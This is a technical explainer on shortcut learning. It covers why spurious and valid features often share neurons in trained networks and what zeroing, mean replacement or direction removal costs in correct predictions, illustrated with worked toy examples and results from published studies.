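# Neurons shared by shortcut and valid features, and why setting them to zero costs correct predictions

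## Shortcuts, valid features and the units of a network

A neural network that classifies photographs learns from labelled examples, and it can come to rely on anything in them that helps predict the label. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network trained to recognise cows may learn both what a cow looks like and that green pasture tends to go with the label "cow". *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates the result with three photographs. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, automatic recognition gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99, the same as "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, it gave "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow". For a third picture, also by the sea, the closest label was "mammal".

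An engineer who wants to repair such a network might find the neurons that respond to grass and switch them off. But some of those neurons may also respond to cows. Switching them off then removes part of what the network has learned about cows, and it may miss animals it used to recognise, including cows on pasture. How often shortcut and valid features share neurons has to be measured, and it varies a good deal between networks.

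Grass is in this example a shortcut feature: a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. The shape of the animal is a valid feature, which does determine the label and keeps predicting it when the data change. Other names abound. Many papers write "spurious" for the shortcut and "core" or "causal" for the valid feature, and Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, prefer "non-robust" and "robust". Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that research communities with the same goal rarely cite each other because each has its own vocabulary. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic and was in fact responding to unrelated signals.)

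The training data alone cannot show which feature is valid. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. Shape, size and position all solved the training task, and shape is the valid feature only because of what people mean by a star. Whether a feature is valid can also depend on the label. Delzer and Bender point out that a cue that misleads for one class, such as grass for "cow", may be proper evidence for another, such as "meadow".

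The shortcut points to the right label on an aligned example, such as a cow on grass or an empty beach, and to the wrong label on a conflicting example, such as a cow on a beach or an empty pasture. Geirhos and colleagues mention a green hillside without animals that a network may label "herd of grazing sheep".

### Why average accuracy hides a shortcut

Two labels, each with or without the shortcut, make four groups. The table gives invented results for 1,000 test photographs. Grass appears in 95% of the photographs with cows and 5% of those without.

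| Group | Type | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, grass | aligned | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Cow, no grass | conflicting | 25 | 10 | 40.0% |
| No cow, grass | conflicting | 25 | 15 | 60.0% |
| No cow, no grass | aligned | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| All | | 1,000 | 965 | 96.5% |

The model's average accuracy of 96.5% is only 1.5 points higher than the score of a rule that checks for grass and nothing else. The conflicting groups make up a twentieth of the pictures, so getting all of them wrong lowers the average by only five points. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the model handles worst, is 40% here.

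Real networks show gaps of the same size. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% in its worst group. Accuracy fell from 94.8% on average to 41.1% in the worst group when the task was to tell blond from dark hair in portraits of celebrities and the shortcut was gender. It fell from 82.5% to 65.7% when the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and the shortcut was a negation word such as "never".

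The networks classified at least 99.9% of even the worst group correctly in training, so they had fitted the rare conflicting examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones. A bird classifier that used only the background would get nearly every conflicting picture wrong, so one that gets 60.0% right must have learned something about birds too.

Measuring worst-group accuracy is possible only if somebody has already identified the shortcut and labelled examples for it. Delzer and Bender found this a serious obstacle in practice, and the measurement was unreliable because a typical validation set has only a handful of conflicting examples.

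Larger models still rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) assembled 124 types of misleading correlation from picture questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and the best of 15 vision-language models answered 37.1% of the resulting test correctly. The questions were chosen because they were hard in this way, so the figure is a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use, but the shortcuts came from real datasets.

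A model can also rely on a shortcut with little effect on its accuracy. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language-model agent to use a search engine and a Python interpreter, and put a tag resembling a web-index reference on every factual question. When the same tag then appeared on school mathematics problems, the agent called the search engine on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, a small difference because an agent can ignore a useless search result. To detect such a shortcut, the experimenter has to measure the behaviour itself, in this case how often the agent searches.

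### How a transformer adds up its answer

Most current language models and many image classifiers are transformers. A transformer splits its input into pieces (words or parts of words in a text, square patches in a picture) and keeps a long list of numbers for each piece. Image transformers often have one extra position with no patch of its own. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin et al., 2026) explains that this position gathers information from the whole picture, and that the network computes its prediction from that position's list.

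Researchers call the list at a given position the residual stream, and it is a running sum. It starts as an encoding of the piece itself. Each component in each layer reads the current sum, computes a result of the same length and adds it. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) states the consequence: at any layer the stream equals the initial encoding plus the outputs of all earlier components,

x = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

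and one can examine each term on its own. The network also rescales the stream at various points before components read it, so a term's share of the sum is only an approximate guide to its share of the answer.

Attention heads are one of the two kinds of component that write to the stream. They move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can read from, averages their contents using those weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream. In the cow picture, a head might move evidence of green texture from the background patches to the position used for the prediction.

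Feed-forward neurons work at one position at a time. A neuron computes a single number from the stream, its activation *a*, and adds

*a* × *w*

to the stream, where *w* is the neuron's output weight vector, a list of numbers that stays the same for every input once training has ended. *Weight Patching* (2026) gives this formula together with the matching one for a head (the head's output times its own output matrix), and takes single neurons and single heads as the basic units on which to intervene. The ResNet50 image classifiers that Sagawa and colleagues trained have no attention heads, but there too a neuron's activation reaches the next layer through fixed weights.

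A neuron with *w* = (2, −1, 0) adds (1, −0.5, 0) at an activation of 0.5 and (6, −3, 0) at an activation of 3. The input changes how much the neuron writes, but not the line along which it writes. A neuron that responds to both cows and grass therefore writes along the same line in both cases, and later layers cannot use this neuron alone to distinguish them. An attention head's output can point in many directions, so one head can carry two features in different directions, but removing the whole head still removes both.

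*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common in transformers, and that the same layer can also contain neurons with a single meaning. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that neurons with several meanings also occur in networks with spare capacity.

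### Attribution scores and zeroing

Removing the units behind a shortcut requires finding them first. An attribution score estimates how much a unit contributes to a chosen output, such as the network's score for "cow".

The method that needs the least computation multiplies the unit's activation by its gradient, the rate at which the output would change if the activation rose slightly. The product estimates how much the output would fall if the activation were set to zero, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all units. But this estimate treats the gradient as constant between the actual activation and zero. Integrated gradients instead average the gradient along the path from a baseline, often zero, to the actual activation, and multiply the average by the distance between the two. Du and colleagues describe how researchers applied this method to input words and found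 that language models relied on negation words. The same calculation can be used for units inside the network.

One can also alter the unit, run the network again and record the change in the output. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (Conan, 2025) describes two versions of this method. Ablation typically sets the unit's output to zero, and activation patching replaces it with the value the same unit produced on a different input. Both measure the unit's effect rather than estimate it, but they require a separate run for every unit.

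The methods can disagree widely about the same neuron. Suppose the output equals a neuron's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that, and the activation is 2. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Gradient times activation gives 0, because the gradient at 2 is zero. Integrated gradients use the average gradient along the path from 0 to 2, which is 0.5 because the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. They give 0.5 × 2 = 1, which matches the drop in output.

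All these scores measure a neuron's importance to an output, without isolating the effect of the grass. A high score for "cow" means that the neuron matters to that answer on those photographs, possibly because of the cow rather than the grass. To tie the neuron to the shortcut, the experimenter has to choose a comparison that isolates the shortcut, such as the same cow with and without grass behind it. With a poor comparison, the experimenter labels neurons that matter to the answer as shortcut neurons, whether or not they respond to the grass.

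Zeroing a unit as an edit, rather than as a test, sets its output to zero for every later input. For a feed-forward neuron, this deletes the term *a* × *w* from the sum at every position, which has the same effect as overwriting *w* with zeros. The later layers keep their weights but receive a stream without this term. Zeroing cannot remove only the part that grass contributed. A gentler variant, mean replacement, sets the output to its average over a dataset, which keeps the constant part of the contribution and deletes the part that varied between inputs.

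### Carrying, decoding and using

The phrase "grass neuron" can mean three different things. A unit *carries* a feature if its output changes when the feature changes and the rest of the input stays the same. For example, adding grass behind the same cow raises the unit's activation. A feature is *decodable* from a unit if a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict the feature from the unit's activation. The network *uses* the feature through that unit if the feature's effect on the unit's output changes the network's answer.

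Decoding is the easiest of the three to establish, but the most likely to mislead about shortcuts. A neuron might separate cows from everything else perfectly and ignore the background. In data with the proportions of the table above, a probe on this neuron would still guess the background correctly 95% of the time, because cows and grass usually occur together. Setting the neuron to zero as a grass neuron would delete only valid knowledge. Delzer and Bender describe the usual precaution for methods that look for a shortcut's direction in a network's activations, which is to compare examples with and without the shortcut within a single class, so that the label cannot stand in for the shortcut.

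A network may represent a feature that has little bearing on its answers. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the model must work out which bracket has to close next. A probe could predict nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task, yet deleting the corresponding directions did not lower accuracy. Cutting the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while cutting a random link lowered it by 0.014.

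These models had two layers with one head each, so the numbers may not carry over to large models. Also, when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the calculation that decides where attention goes, they found that depth and distance did affect it. A removal that changes nothing is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the network didn't use what was removed, because the network may get the same information another way.

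A neuron may carry both grass and cow. Setting it to zero will lose few correct predictions if other neurons supply enough evidence of the cow, but many if the network depends on it for animals that no other neuron detects. Attribution scores computed one unit at a time measure this only partly, because they leave out what the remaining units can do once several have been removed. When can removing whole units eliminate a shortcut, and how many correct predictions does the network lose as a result?

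## Why training puts both features into the same unit

Removing whole units eliminates a shortcut with little loss of correct predictions only if training has put the shortcut in units of its own. There are several explanations of why it often does not. One is simple algebra, another rests on toy models, and one is still a conjecture. A body of theory predicts the opposite, with the shortcut and the valid feature in separate parts of the network.

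### Nearly equal gradients

In a simple example, a unit's input is *a·v* + *b·s*, where *a* and *b* are weights that training adjusts. The valid feature *v* is +1 for a cow and −1 for no cow, and the shortcut *s* is +1 for grass and −1 for no grass. The two features agree in 95% of the training examples. The error signal *g* is the rate at which the loss would fall if the unit's input rose slightly. Gradient descent changes *a* in proportion to E[*gv*] and *b* in proportion to E[*gs*], where E is the average over these examples.

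On aligned examples *s* equals *v*, so both weights get the same push. On conflicting examples *s* equals −*v*, so the pushes are opposite:

E[*gv*] = 0.95 · E[*gv* | aligned] + 0.05 · E[*gv* | conflict]

E[*gs*] = 0.95 · E[*gv* | aligned] − 0.05 · E[*gv* | conflict]

The two updates therefore differ by only 0.1 · E[*gv* | conflict]. This holds for any loss and any activation function, because *g* already includes the effect of everything after the unit's input. At the start of training, the errors are about equally large on all examples, and *b*'s update is then 90% of *a*'s. The same is true of every unit that receives both features as input, so all of these units learn both.

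The two weights can diverge later. The equations have an exact solution in the simplest case, where the unit's input is also the network's output, the target is *v*, the loss is half the squared error, and both weights start at zero. For small steps, time in the table is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size.

| Time | *a* | *b* | Error on aligned examples | Error on conflicting examples |
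|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| 1.6 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

There are nineteen times as many aligned examples as conflicting ones. At about time 1.6, the error on an aligned example falls below a nineteenth of the error on a conflicting one. The conflicting examples then outweigh the aligned ones in the update to *b*, so *b* starts to fall while *a* keeps rising. But *b* takes another 7.5 units of time to lose half of its peak value, because only a twentieth of the data pushes it down.

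In practice, the correction may never be completed. Training may stop too early, or the network may memorise the few conflicting examples, as the bird classifiers of Sagawa and colleagues did, which leaves almost no error to push the shortcut weight down. The logistic loss, which is common in classification, can also prevent full correction. With this loss, *b* in this example settles near 1.47 instead of returning to zero, while *a* keeps growing slowly.

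In the table, *a* is always larger than *b*, so the output has the right sign even for a cow on a beach. The unit would get such pictures wrong if grass were easier to detect than cows and *b* became larger than *a*. The features can mix without this happening, but only if earlier layers have already computed both in a form that the unit can use. Theories of separate subnetworks start from inputs that don't meet this condition.

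### More features than neurons

Superposition is another way for features to end up in the same neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a network that compresses a list of features and then tries to restore it. The input *x* holds *n* features, each of which is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

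*h* = *Wx*, *x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *c*),

where *h* has only *m* numbers, *m* is smaller than *n*, *c* is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W* is the direction that stands for one feature. If two of these directions are not at right angles, the presence of one feature disturbs the restored value of the other, which is called interference.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on how often they occurred. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension, and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference between them seldom does harm, and the ReLU removes much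 of the remaining interference.

A shortcut and a valid feature are correlated by definition, since both correlate with the label. Elhage and colleagues tested correlated features by making pairs that were always present or absent together, though their exact values were independent. With two pairs in two dimensions, the network put the two features in each pair at right angles. With three pairs there was no room for this, so it placed them side by side. When the features occurred often enough, the two in each pair merged. For features *p* and *q*, the network kept only (*p* + *q*)/√2 and dropped (*p* − *q*)/√2. No pair merged when the features were present in less than about 5% of inputs, and all three did when they were present in 25% to 50%.

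Merging the cow and grass features would be very harmful. Their sum, *v* + *s*, is 2 or −2 on aligned examples and 0 on conflicting ones, while their difference, *v* − *s*, is 0 on aligned examples. With 95% agreement, the sum contains 95% of the total variance and the difference 5%. A network with room for only one number loses the least variance by keeping the sum, but the sum doesn't show whether a conflicting picture contains a cow.

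The toy model does not show that real classifiers do this. It has to reconstruct every feature, whereas a classifier only has to get the label right and could drop the grass. The toy model also merges features only when space is short. When there is enough room, it favours keeping correlated features at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) reports broadly similar behaviour in a different toy model, but for features that are independent of each other.

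More realistic correlations strengthen the case for overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network to record which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages from Wikipedia. Words that tend to occur together received overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped the network restore "Christmas". This useful interference also allows smaller weights. The squared weights must add up to about *d* to keep *d* features distinct, but only to about *m*, the number of dimensions, if the network relies on the correlations. Clusters of related words were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they came back at 800 when training included weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

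The saving depends on the correlations staying the same. Prieto and colleagues note that when test data don't follow the training correlations, the interference no longer lines up with the signal. In a photo of a cow on a beach, for example, the missing grass counts as evidence against the label "cow".

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes this "structural" interference, which follows from relations in the data, from the incidental kind. Structural overlap should recur when the same network is retrained, and there is some evidence that it does. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared how six classes were arranged in two dimensions across ten training runs. The average correlation between arrangements was 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.92 when they were all correlated. If the same holds for shortcuts, retraining from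 a different random start would not separate them from the valid feature.

### Features rotated against the neurons

Two features can have directions at right angles and still share every neuron. Take a hidden layer with two neurons, one carrying *v* and the other *s*, and an output that reads only the first. Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, so that the neurons carry

*h*₁ = (*v* − *s*)/√2 and *h*₂ = (*v* + *s*)/√2,

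and let the output be (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2. This again equals *v*. Both networks give the same answer to every input, although in the rotated one both neurons carry both features.

Any linear hidden layer can be rotated without changing the network's output if the next layer's weights are adjusted to match. Suppose the layer computes *Wx* and the output is *UWx*. For any rotation *O*, replacing *W* with *OW* and *U* with *UO*ᵀ gives *UO*ᵀ*OWx*, which equals *UWx* because *O*ᵀ*O* is the identity. The loss and the sum of the squared weights also stay the same. This proves only that, in a linear layer, neither the loss nor weight decay favours either one feature per neuron or mixed neurons. Almost all rotations mix the features, so a network that ends up in an arbitrary one will have mixed neurons.

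A nonlinearity such as ReLU removes this freedom. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating before applying it gives a different result from rotating afterwards. The neurons' axes then matter, and features may line up with them. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their model, which had ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature if features were present at least half of the time. When features were rare, every neuron represented several, and at intermediate frequencies the network had both kinds of neuron. The freedom returns wherever neurons stay above zero, because ReLU is linear there. When Elhage and colleagues allowed the hidden layer a constant term, training made the constants positive and the ReLU no longer had any effect.

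When the loss does not determine whether features share a neuron, the starting weights and the details of training can. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that, in one toy task, starting the neurons with negative constants produced more neurons with a single meaning without increasing the loss, even when there were fewer neurons than features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which random starting weights place several features near the same neuron and a penalty that favours sparse activity then keeps them there, even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists noise during training as another cause. It also reports no superposition in networks trained on algorithmic tasks, so not every network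 is short of neurons.

Under some conditions, giving each feature its own neuron minimizes the combined penalty on a network's activity and weights. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear networks that must reconstruct all their inputs and whose neurons cannot have negative activity. Suppose *v* (cow) and *s* (grass) are each 1 when present and −1 when absent. A neuron for *v* + *s* needs a constant of 2 added to keep its activity from going negative, because the sum can fall to −2, whereas separate neurons for *v* and *s* need 1 each. If the penalty is the square of the activity, the constants add 4 to it in the shared neuron and 2 in total in the separate ones. A neuron for *v* − *s* needs no constant if the features always agree, but it needs 2 as soon as the data contain grass without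 a cow. Cows without grass have the same effect on a neuron for *s* − *v*.

The general theorem gives an exact condition for separation, which cow and grass meet if both kinds of conflicting example occur, however rarely. So correlation alone does not make mixing optimal in this setting. Dorrell and colleagues saw the same tendency in nonlinear networks, where deleting extreme combinations of the variables caused far more mixing than correlating the variables while keeping all combinations. In one of these tasks, however, the separation disappeared when they removed the constraints on activity and weights. An ordinary classifier also does not have to reconstruct the shortcut, and it may not reach the optimal solution.

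### Features inherited from pretraining

Many classifiers are made by fine-tuning a network that was already trained on a larger dataset. Suppose a neuron in the original network responds to both cows and pasture. Increasing the weight from this neuron to the label "cow" may lower the error quickly, but it makes the classifier use both features. In that case, the neuron already combined the features before fine-tuning, and the new data only determine how strongly the classifier uses it.

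This explanation is a conjecture, and the available evidence is indirect. To test it properly, researchers would need to identify the neurons behind each feature before fine-tuning and track them during it. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in the language model GPT-2, the 30% of neurons most active on positive film reviews and the 30% most active on negative ones overlap by more than 60%. Two random sets of that size would overlap by 30%. But a neuron that responds strongly to any text would be in both sets, so the overlap is weak evidence about particular features.

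Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found that a probe can often decode the valid feature from the last layer of a pretrained image network from the start. Networks trained from random weights on the bird photographs did not learn the feature at all. Pretraining clearly supplies knowledge of the valid feature, but a probe that reads all the neurons together cannot show whether any of them also encode the background.

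### Theories of separate subnetworks

Qiu and colleagues also give the most detailed argument that training should separate the two features. Each of their inputs is a list of +1s and −1s. In a typical experiment, the valid feature is the product of ten of these numbers and the shortcut is the product of four others. Changing any one number in a product reverses the product's sign, so a neuron cannot compute either feature from a single number, and several neurons have to compute it together.

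In a network with 100 hidden neurons and 90% aligned examples, the neurons split into two groups. Some developed large weights on the shortcut's inputs early in training and kept them. Others, whose weights had not grown in this early phase, later developed weights on the valid feature's inputs. The same division appeared in a network with four layers, where neurons in each group received input mainly from neurons of the same group in the layer below. A separation in early layers can therefore persist in later ones, where the features are already partly computed.

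The theory attributes the order of events to the strength of the initial gradients. With *n* inputs, the gradient towards a product shrinks by a factor of roughly √*n* for each extra factor in the product, so the network initially learns the shorter product much faster. Once the network predicts as well as the shortcut allows, less error remains for learning the valid feature. If a fraction λ of the examples is aligned, the gradient towards the valid feature falls to 4λ(1 − λ) of its value without the correlation, which is 36% for λ = 0.9 and 19% for λ = 0.95.

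If a neuron has learned the shortcut, and each of its weights on the shortcut's inputs is larger than the sum of its weights on the valid feature's inputs, the shortcut's inputs alone decide whether the neuron is on or off. The gradient towards the valid feature's inputs then averages to zero, and the neuron stays as it is. Qiu and colleagues prove this for a network that already consists of two parts, each of which responds to its own feature with constant strength. They say that it would be difficult to prove the parts stay disjoint during training, and that real data might not keep the two features completely separate, as their data do.

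The shortcut is much easier to remove when separate neurons encode it and the valid feature. Qiu and colleagues kept the hidden neurons fixed and retrained only the output weights on data in which half of the examples were conflicting. The average output weight of the neurons for the valid feature fell from 1.53 to 0.57, while that of the shortcut neurons fell from 0.97 to 0.01, leaving the shortcut with almost no influence.

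Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, ask whether training strengthens the subnetwork for the shortcut feature or the one for the valid feature. They treat each training example as a player that pushes the weights towards one of the two subnetworks. Each player's payoff is the fall in its own loss. In this model, updates computed from the whole dataset favour the shortcut subnetwork, while updates from small random batches favour the valid one. In their experiments with coloured handwritten digits, the network learned the colour early and the digit later, and smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour.

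But this model assumes the separation rather than deriving it. Li and colleagues divide the neurons into two disjoint sets from the start, and assume that connections between the sets have a negligible effect in the long run and that the pushes towards the two subnetworks are at right angles. If one neuron carried both features, a push towards one would also strengthen the other, and the payoffs would have to be recalculated. The theory can help explain which feature wins in a network that has already separated them, but it isn't evidence that networks separate them.

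The gradient argument and the theory of Qiu and colleagues reach different conclusions largely because they assume different inputs. In the gradient argument, a neuron receives already computed features that predict the label almost equally well, and it learns to use both. In the theory, the network must compute each feature from a separate set of inputs, one feature is much easier than the other, and the neurons that learn the easy one become unavailable for the other. Photographs fit neither description exactly. Cow and grass occupy different pixels, but a convolutional network such as ResNet50 applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, so the same weights process both. Even so, Qiu and colleagues found few shared neurons in the last layer of several image classifiers, so mixing is not inevitable in photographs either.

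## A two-neuron network worked by hand

Two neurons are enough to work out what zeroing costs when both features share a unit. As before, *v* (cow) and *s* (grass) are +1 when present and −1 when absent, and they agree in 95% of the examples. Photographs with and without cows are equally common, and the label is *v*. The neurons compute

*h*₁ = 0.6*v* + 0.8*s* and *h*₂ = 0.8*v* − 0.6*s*,

and the output is

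1.56*h*₁ + 0.08*h*₂ = *v* + 1.2*s*,

plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise stands for everything else that affects the answer. It enters after the neurons, so editing them does not change it. The network answers "cow" when the output is positive.

On an aligned example, the output before noise is 2.2 on the correct side of zero, or 4.4 standard deviations of the noise, so accuracy is almost exactly 100%. On a conflicting example, the output before noise is 0.2 on the wrong side, and the network is right only when the noise outweighs this, which it does in 34.5% of cases. Average accuracy is 96.7%.

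### Ranking and zeroing the neurons

A neuron's score for a feature is its response to the feature multiplied by its output weight. For grass, *h*₁ scores 1.56 × 0.8 = 1.248 and *h*₂ scores −0.048. For cows, the scores are 0.936 and 0.064. So *h*₁ is at the top of both the shortcut list and the valid list.

Ranking the neurons by response alone would give a different result. *h*₁ responds more to grass than *h*₂ does (0.8 against 0.6), and *h*₂ responds more to cows. If each list held only the top neuron, the lists would not overlap, and *h*₁ would look like a pure shortcut neuron even though it supplies 93.6% of the valid signal in the output.

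| Edit | Output before noise | Aligned | Conflicting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *v* + 1.2*s* | 100% | 34.5% | 96.7% |
| Zero *h*₁ | 0.064*v* − 0.048*s* | 51.3% | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| Zero *h*₂ | 0.936*v* + 1.248*s* | 100% | 26.6% | 96.3% |
| Remove the direction of *s* | *v* | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Zeroing *h*₁ raises worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 51.3% and shrinks the gap between the groups from 65.5 points to 7.6. The network is now close to guessing, which would get 50% in every group, though these two results would look like success if reported alone. If a classifier with two labels starts below 50% in its worst group, an edit that just makes its predictions nearly random will raise that figure. The portrait classifier of Sagawa and colleagues started at 41.1%. To judge a published gain in worst-group accuracy, a reader also needs the accuracy on aligned examples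 and the score that guessing would get.

After zeroing, the network's remaining signal, 0.064*v* − 0.048*s*, still has the right sign in all four groups, but it is tiny compared with the noise. Raising the output weight of *h*₂ from 0.08 to 5 would bring accuracy to 97.7% on aligned examples and 100% on conflicting ones. An experiment that retrains the output weights after zeroing therefore does not measure the damage from zeroing alone.

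### Removing a direction instead

Written as a pair, the two activations are

(*h*₁, *h*₂) = *v* × (0.6, 0.8) + *s* × (0.8, −0.6).

The network represents the shortcut along the direction (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying *h*₁ by 0.8 and *h*₂ by −0.6 and adding the results gives exactly *s*, the amount of this direction present in the activations. Subtracting *s* × (0.8, −0.6) from the activations leaves *v* × (0.6, 0.8), and the output becomes *v*. Accuracy is then 97.7% in both groups. Accuracy on aligned examples falls by 2.3 points because grass no longer helps classify them. All of the valid signal remains because the two directions are at right angles; otherwise, removing one would also remove part of the other.

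The experimenter has to find the right direction, though. Comparing photographs with and without grass while keeping *v* the same gives (1.6, −1.2), which is the right direction. Comparing all photographs with grass to all photographs without it gives (2.68, 0.24), because 95% of the photographs with grass also contain a cow. This direction lies almost along *h*₁. Removing it leaves accuracy at 49.6% on aligned examples and 43.3% on conflicting ones, which is worse than zeroing *h*₁.

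### Two kinds of loss

So far, the average activation of *h*₁ has been zero. Suppose it is 3 instead, so that *h*₁ = 3 + 0.6*v* + 0.8*s*, and that the output includes a constant of −4.68 to cancel 1.56 × 3. The unedited network makes the same predictions as before. But zeroing *h*₁ now leaves the constant uncancelled, which shifts every output by −4.68. The network then never predicts "cow", so it misclassifies exactly the photographs that contain one.

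Mean replacement sets *h*₁ to 3 and avoids this shift. Accuracy returns to 51.3% and 58.9%, the same as for zeroing without a resting value. It can't go higher, because a constant gives the later layers no information about whether there is a cow. Zeroing therefore causes two kinds of loss: it gives the neuron an unsuitable value, and it removes the information carried by the neuron's variation. A better replacement value reduces only the first.

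The choice of data for the mean matters too. The mean of *h*₁ over cows on grass alone is 4.4, and setting *h*₁ to that value would make the network answer "cow" every time. Directional edits also need the mean subtracted first. With the resting value in place, removing everything along (0.8, −0.6) without this step would shift all outputs by −2.88.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the two kinds of loss "deletion" and "spoofing". In spoofing, the inserted value acts as false information, so later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that keeps the edited model's predictions closest to the original ones. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better on average, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average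 of the losses for different constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

They tested this on GPT-2 small, with sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, replacing the output with the best constant caused 11.1% as much loss as zeroing it and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean. Most of the importance these components appeared to have under zeroing therefore came from the value put in their place.

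### Replacement values in real transformers

Other experiments found much smaller differences between replacing neurons with zero and replacing them with their mean. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, randomly chose neurons (single numbers inside attention heads) and replaced them for every input with zero, the mean, values resampled from other inputs, or the "peak", the neuron's most common activation. The table gives accuracy after they replaced half of these neurons. OPT and Mistral predict the next word, RoBERTa fills in missing words, and ViT classifies images.

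| Model | Unedited | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1% | 44.5% | 42.4% | 41.8% | 26.0–29.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 17.9–27.0% |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% | 16.1–24.8% |
| ViT Base | 80.3% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.3% |

Replacing neurons with zero, their mean or their peak gave accuracies within four points of each other in every model. Most of these neurons have activations spread around zero, so the three constants are often nearly the same number. With 90% of the neurons replaced, Mistral's accuracy was between 9.5% and 11.7% for all three. Resampling did much worse with 50% replaced, but the values came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels. Values from ordinary inputs would probably do less harm.

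Peak replacement had a small advantage in the language models, but it can fail badly when a neuron has two peaks. Without a resting value, *h*₁ in the two-neuron network has equally high peaks at 1.4 and −1.4. Setting it permanently to 1.4 would again make the network answer "cow" every time. Pochinkov and colleagues show a real neuron with two peaks, neither at zero.

Resting values help explain why studies disagree about zeroing. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammatical accuracy after zeroing and after mean replacement. The two drops had a correlation of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose average activations were close to zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages often differed from zero. This is a rough test because the experimenters used one mean for all units rather than a separate one for each. Since Li and Janson also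 worked with a GPT-2 model, their 11.1% may overstate the problem for other models.

When a task depends on the edited attention heads, it can matter little whether they are set to zero or to their mean. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most to a test of school mathematics. Performance on the test fell by 40.6% when these heads were set to zero and by 36.3% when they were set to their mean. Setting five random heads to zero reduced it by about 6%.

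The choice of replacement value matters more when an experiment replaces most of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared the three standard replacements: zeros, means and resampled values. Their results agreed to within seven points when only a small set of components was removed. When that set was kept and everything else was replaced, 33% of predictions survived with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Setting a few shortcut units to zero is closer to the removal test, but setting a large part of a layer to zero may not be.

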